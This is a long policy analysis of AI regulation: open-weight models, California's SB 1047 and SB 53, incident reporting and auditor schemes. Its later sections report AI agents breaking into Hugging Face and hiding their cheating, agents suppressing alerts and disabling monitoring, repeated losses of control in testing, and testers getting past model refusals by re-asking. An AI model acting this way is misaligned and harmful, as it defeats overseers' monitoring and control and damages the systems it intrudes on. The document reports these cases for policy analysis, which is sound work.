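Reliability critics disagree about openness. In May 2023, Gary Marcus told TechCrunch that releasing LLaMA was "a little bit careless", because Meta had apparently consulted nobody outside the company. He thought the right policy would probably allow "a fair degree of open source" with some limits on how people deploy it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more favourable to open weights. In their 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that computer security has generally improved when people dealt with flaws openly rather than trying to hide them, but they accept that open AI needs guardrails. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that free tools for finding software flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and that defenders came to rely on them. They also press supporters of nonproliferation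 to say where they would stop, arguing that a government that wants to keep a capability from attackers will end up restricting open weights and perhaps access to closed models.

David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker distrust "open" AI for a different reason, arguing in "Open (For Business)" (2023) that it often serves the large firms that release it. Outside programmers improve the firm's tools for free and build products that fit its systems, while the firm can use the language of openness to resist regulation. A start-up that downloads a free model still has to rent computing power, usually from a large company. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, since they think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing. Open weights therefore do more to reduce a hospital's dependence on a particular model developer than on the technology industry's largest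 firms.

Catastrophic-risk advocates are split too. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts his view with that of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

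Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, argued in 2025 that open models that can help with biological weapons would probably lead to many deaths. But he was reluctant to campaign against releasing them because they also help safety researchers and show the public what AI can do, which may reduce the larger risk of losing control of AI. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US should make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones.

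### How far open models trail

According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Several organisations have estimated how long ago the best closed models were at the same level. The American estimates come from Epoch AI and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

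| Source | What it measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

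The gap is not clearly closing. AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate has risen slightly from about three months in October 2025. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The models that AISI matched with GLM-5.2 also predate Anthropic's Mythos, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat Mythos's jump in capability on the same schedule. When the British and American institutes jointly tested the newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

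An attacker can do a lot with the second-best model if nothing restrains the model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### What review before release can do

For a closed model, the lag of four to seven months, plus a month of early access during a review, gives defenders five to eight months to prepare. A hospital group that needs a year to replace its old software would still be exposed for four to seven months. The Firefox study suggests that defenders must also deliver their fixes quickly, since a published fix can help an attacker find the flaw.

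For an open-weight model, the review is the last chance to prevent a mistake. Seger and colleagues recommend that testers consider how people might modify the model after release, so testing with the safeguards on is not enough. If the results are worrying, the developer can offer the model only through its own service for some months before publishing the weights.

The developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text on hazardous biology before training, and the models stayed poor at the subject even after a lot of further training on it. But a user who already has the missing text can still put it in the prompt. The method also seems less suited to preventing hacking, which draws on much the same skills as fixing software.

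A national review binds only the developers that the government can reach. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after its release and could not have prevented that release, though defenders can use the results to learn what attackers can now get for free. A unilateral US ban on open release would mostly take American models off the market. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes instead that American developers release capable open models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, they would get an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate on security. The plan needs models good enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that this range may be narrow.

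### How the law treats open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules. A developer that publishes the weights and lets everyone use, change and share the model does not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence limits who may use it, as the licence for Meta's Llama 2 does.

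The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, but the Act's compute threshold may miss some of the best open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly half the threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. The Commission could designate such a model by name, which would put duties on its developer but would not affect copies already in circulation. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are larger and may cross the threshold.

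Open release weakens rules about use much less. The Act's high-risk duties will apply to a hiring tool whether its model is open or closed, because they bind the company that sells the tool and the employer that uses it. Rules that hold developers responsible for what others do with a model are harder to apply. Kapoor and colleagues say that developers of open models may find such rules impossible to meet, and critics of California's SB 1047 raised the same objection.

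President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the US Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework leaves out open models, so the government's main review before release does not cover the models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

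American restrictions would face legal and practical difficulties. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

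China may restrict its own models. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on advanced AI, citing the risk that criminals or other hostile groups could use it to attack critical infrastructure. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists several criteria for models, including 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Meanwhile, companies must register covered exports in advance, although *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) notes that what counts as exporting a model is not obvious.

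If Beijing held back China's best open models, it could give defenders far more time than an American review can. But its draft export curbs do not cover technology that is already public, and they offer open-source developers simpler procedures such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Chinese companies may therefore be able to keep publishing much as before.

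## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California nearly made the developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener also wrote. Many people in this debate took a public position on SB 1047, so we can compare their general views on regulation with their responses to a specific bill.

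### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

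Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
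- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

A developer's duties began before training and continued after release:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut it down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy.
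2. Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not go ahead.
3. Every year from 2026, an independent auditor had to check that the developer was complying, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
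4. After a safety incident, the developer had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general.

Cloud companies also had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

Under SB 1047, developers would have decided for themselves whether a model's risk was reasonable, without needing a licence or other official approval in advance. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute the first time and up to 30% after that. A developer that had spent $140 million on computing, like the one in the earlier chatbot example, would have risked up to $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought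 damages and a court order, but the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

The whistleblower protections covered employees who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. They also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

Wiener had accepted several amendments two weeks before the final votes, many of them at Anthropic's request. They changed the bill in four main ways:

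- A planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared, leaving a nine-member board inside an existing agency.
- Company officers no longer risked prosecution for perjury if they made false statements about compliance.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen.
- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before they caused harm or an imminent threat.

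The last change mattered most to the bill's purpose because a penalty that comes after a catastrophe, like ordinary liability, may be tiny compared with the damage. The attorney general could still have asked a judge to order a developer to comply before anything went wrong.

### Supporters, and some who kept quiet

As one would expect from catastrophic-risk advocates, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 to support SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

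Gary Marcus also wanted Newsom to sign the bill, although he argued in an essay that month that it would not be nearly enough. Marcus is not very worried about extinction, but he has long wanted outside checks on large AI companies, and SB 1047 offered some.

Anthropic first said it would support the bill only with amendments. After most of them were adopted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though the company was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, which would have been stricter than the bill. OpenAI could prefer a federal law to a state one without contradicting that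 request, but no federal law was close to passing.

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender do not seem to have publicly endorsed or opposed the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restrictions on developers suggests they would have disliked much of it. But they have also called for mandatory transparency and whistleblower protections, both of which the bill included.

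### Four kinds of objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. This is a weak objection to the final text, because nothing in it depends on human extinction. The bill covered cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage without AI. LeCun could more reasonably have objected that the models of 2024 were too weak to carry out such an attack, but that objection is much less convincing now that a model has completed a simulated takeover of a company network.

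Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, objected that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison works well for a hiring tool, since the harm depends on how the employer uses it, but less well for the hypothetical blackout. Someone with a motor still has to know how to build a bomb, whereas a capable model might supply most of the attacker's expertise.

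Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source developers, universities and small companies. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off, and that developers would become responsible for what others did with their models. By the final votes, amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which addressed part of her objection. But a developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from posing an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do after publishing a model's weights.

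The clause on fine-tuned copies was also badly drafted. Read literally, it included only copies that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, although a user can remove a model's refusals for far less. A court would have had to work out what the legislature meant.

Li's objection applied mostly to future models, because Meta's largest open model in 2024 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well below the bill's threshold. Few universities could spend $100 million on a training run, so the bill would have affected them mainly if it had discouraged companies from releasing large models for them to use.

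Li also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She was right about the text, but the bill did not necessarily take attention away from those problems. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had warned in 2023 that concern about catastrophe would crowd out concern about present harm, but in 2024, at least, California legislators addressed both. The same legislature passed SB 1120, the law on health insurers' use of AI, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before his veto.

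### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made two main criticisms of SB 1047. The first was that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The second was that its requirements did not depend on "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" or takes part in critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

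A reliability critic could have made the second criticism. The first is at least as useful to a catastrophic-risk advocate, who may fear a small model trained on biological data more than a large chatbot. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The complaint about basic functions is half right. The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, so they would not have needed extra tests when a customer used it to summarise emails. But if the model posed an unreasonable risk in an attacker's hands, the developer could not have released it even for summarising emails.

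Neither criticism is a strong reason to have no law. If a bill about catastrophes leaves out hospital software, the legislature can cover it in another bill, and it can amend the first bill to add small but dangerous models. Newsom had a fair point about those models, because the $100 million minimum would have stopped the state agency from adding them itself.

Newsom may well have believed his criticisms of SB 1047, but his later decisions suggest that other considerations mattered more to him. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires less of companies but has the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and also applies regardless of where a model is used. A few weeks after signing it, he vetoed the broader version of the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which was entirely about critical decisions. The bills he rejected would generally have cost companies more than the ones he signed. Before vetoing SB 1047,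 he had said publicly that it might have a chilling effect on open-source developers, and he began his veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI. Wiener said Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both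 for going too far and for not going far enough. A bill with a poorly placed threshold can do both, but Wiener was right that Newsom did not say what a better threshold would be.

### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would ask experts to develop more workable rules. The leaders of the working group were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version that June.

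The report took no position on particular bills. It argued that governments know too little about frontier models because developers hold most of the evidence, and it cited the history of tobacco companies, which had kept what they knew about smoking from the public. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report harmful incidents, that independent parties evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. It warned against relying on training compute alone to decide which models to regulate.

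Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrow bill about whistleblowers and public computing. After the report, he expanded it to require published safety plans and incident reports. Much of the bill follows the working group's advice, but it does not require independent evaluation, and lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from an earlier draft.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous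 year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. The company largely decides the framework's content but must then follow it. This makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, although the company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

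Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, stating what the model is for and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

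Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
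- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The law defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as the FRONTIER Act. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

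### How the two bills differ

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of computing, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Company size | No test | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care, and be in place before training | The company chooses the content, publishes it and must follow it |
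| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the company publishes its report |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
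| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is no more than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue, and far less for the leading ones. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit are likely to worry large developers more.

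SB 53 also does little about Newsom's objection to regulating by size. Its preamble acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may need another law when they do. The revenue test makes size matter more, because a small company has to publish very little about the dangers of even an extremely capable model.

Several participants in the debate over SB 1047 responded more favorably to SB 53. Anthropic, which had been uncertain about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not repeat its outright opposition, but asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by meeting federal or European commitments. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. Li helped write the report that informed SB 53. Because SB 53 was a much weaker bill, it is unclear how many of them had changed their minds.

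Other groups took the same side on both bills. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, were among the sponsors of SB 53 listed in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, said SB 53 would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Reliability critics often say something similar, but many of them want strict rules about those demonstrable harms. The Chamber of Progress has less reason to want such rules because it lobbies for companies that would have to obey them.

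### SB 53 in its first year

The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the law keeps individual reports out of public records and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

The first prominent complaint came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour once the model reached a high level of cyber capability. OpenAI treated the new model as having reached that level but did not add the safeguards. It replied that they were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had complied with the law. No public enforcement action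 seems to have followed. The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, since it is harder to hold a company to a vague promise.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to classify under SB 53. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high threshold for reporting, and that advocates of stricter rules want it lowered to cover such hacks. The break-in killed or injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The agents did try to hide their cheating. OpenAI could argue that this happened inside a test, but the state could answer that the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

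Another episode fits the fourth kind better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, OpenAI could not use the exception for tests, but the state would still have to show that the agents had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

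SB 1047 would have made reporting much more likely in both cases. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill might not have prevented the break-in, because its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to evaluations. But before training the model, OpenAI would have needed reasonable security and a way to shut the model down, and an auditor would have checked for both.

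On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from his office, accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

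Bonta's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. Bonta has also asked for a court order to change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies could matter far more. His reliance on general laws suggests that SB 53 gave him little to use against unsafe testing, as opposed to misleading statements or a company's violations of its own safety framework.

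Newsom had by then returned to several ideas from the bill he vetoed. In September he ordered a study of independent audits, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was still guiding policy. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy noted that SB 1047 had gone further by requiring safeguards before training, according to UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*. Alex Hanna, of Gebru's DAIR Institute, thought the order showed concern about AI but no intention to restrict it radically.

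The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, are tougher than she expected. The advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Their recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection, and officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The shutdown power would give the state more direct power than SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected, which only required developers to be able to shut a model down.

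The state could also limit the use of AI in designing more powerful AI. The report advises against imposing this limit immediately, and *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, criticises the delay.

Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 working group, welcomed the recommendations in his role as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office in January, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. By 26 November he had not called a special session, because legislative leaders had not yet agreed to one (Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026)). His successor, Xavier Becerra, says he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

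### A medical chatbot and a legal chatbot

In the earlier example, a frontier chatbot's wrong drug doses kill 200 people over a year. Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths are separate incidents.

SB 1047 was less clear. It did not require the deaths to come from a single incident. It covered mass casualties from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime of gross negligence if a person did it. Someone whose extremely careless advice kills a patient can be guilty of involuntary manslaughter. The attorney general might have argued that the chatbot met this definition, in which case its developer should have checked for lethal medical advice before release.

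A court might well have rejected that argument. The bill did not define mass casualties, its preamble is about weapons and cyberattacks, and many wrong answers are careless but not criminally so. The bill would also have been a roundabout way to regulate medical advice, since it would not have covered a chatbot that killed five people a year, or a medicines app from a small company that had only bought access to someone else's model.

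Suppose a chatbot tells a Californian tenant that she has 30 days to answer an eviction suit, when the law gives her ten court days. She misses the deadline and loses her home. Neither bill would have required anyone to test the chatbot on housing law, report the mistake or compensate her. That would be true even if the chatbot repeated the error thousands of times, because giving a tenant the wrong date by mistake is not a crime.

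The November recommendations also deal only with catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters, though they argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later. That is plausible, but an auditor who can test a model's hacking skills would still need doctors and housing lawyers to check the model's advice. For now, ordinary consumer law offers more help. At least eight states are suing OpenAI, partly over dangerous medical advice, and they did not need a frontier AI law to do so.

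SB 53 might even help a developer slightly in such a case. The report it requires for each new model must state any general restrictions on use. The developer could use the report to warn against relying on the model for medical or legal advice, then cite that warning if the patient's family or the tenant sued.

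## Shared measures and the fight over state law

Some requirements in California's two bills have support well beyond the people who fear catastrophe. In November 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose licensing, wrote an essay with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who all co-wrote *AI 2027*, to set out what both sides could accept. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

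The essay proposes measures that all its authors support. Developers of frontier models would have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would evaluate the systems during and at the end of training. The law would protect whistleblowers better, and outside researchers would have a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action over good-faith testing. The essay also says that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons on its own. None of its authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

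They disagreed about what comes later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also think that outside controls will eventually fail against superhuman systems, so developers must make the systems' aims match ours. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on outside controls.

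The policy agreement in the essay is mostly about finding out what AI companies are doing. The essay does not mention licences or liability. A government could start collecting this information before anyone settles the argument about 2030, but a law has to specify which facts companies must report and to whom, and reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates often want different facts.

### What counts as an incident

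Under a typical reporting law, a developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident and, if so, reports it to an official in confidence. The official can investigate, warn other companies or publish totals.

A catastrophic-risk advocate may think one report of an agent escaping its test environment justifies new safeguards at every laboratory. One report of a wrong drug dose is much less informative. Fifty wrong doses in a million conversations is a failure rate of 0.005%, while fifty in 10,000 is 0.5%, so a regulator also needs to know how much people use the product. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, does not itself require that usage figure.

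The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws and finds that the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, but left out cases where a model deceives its developer. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes them.

| Event | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
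|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong dose kills a patient | No report | No report | No report |
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to disable monitoring during ordinary work | Report, if this materially increases catastrophic risk | No report for deception alone | Report, on the same condition as SB 53 |

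Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI might have had to report each of its more than 80 losses of control within 72 hours, although the bill does not define loss of control. The three columns agree in the wrong-dose case.

Some legislators have tried to cover both kinds of event. In Illinois, state representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have the attorney general collect reports about chatbots as well as frontier models. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk uses. Once its reporting rules for those uses take effect, companies will have to report deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that illegally rejected women could therefore cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone.

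### Who picks the auditor

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or whether the promises were good enough. If a developer promises to test its models for hacking skills once a year, an auditor who checks only compliance will look for a record of the test, while one who judges adequacy will ask whether once a year is often enough for a model that changes every month.

The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The largest developers would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough and to report at least every six months. In both cases, the developer would choose and pay the auditor.

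The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, limits auditors' conflicts of interest. For the yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Licensed auditors send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer version first. The government must revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored.

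These are sensible rules, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. The threat of losing a licence is a strong deterrent only if someone discovers the auditor's failure, and with a catastrophic risk, no one may discover it until the catastrophe happens. A government could assign auditors instead, if there were enough of them. The bill asks for an annual report on whether the market has enough auditors and how independent they are.

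| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | No licence, but rules against financial ties |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | Whether it reduces catastrophic risk enough | The Commerce Department |
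| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer's work on catastrophic risk | No licensing system |
| California's SB 813, first version | The developer, from state-approved bodies | Whether a model meets the body's standards | The state |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company | Its internal controls | Nobody with legal power to enforce it |

Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026, is the only one of the three state frontier laws that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. The White House accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

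None of these schemes requires an auditor to check whether a chatbot gives the right dose. The nearest American example of an audit for everyday harm is in New York City. Employers there that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these summaries from 391 employers and found 18. Each employer judges whether the law covers its tool, so nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking it.

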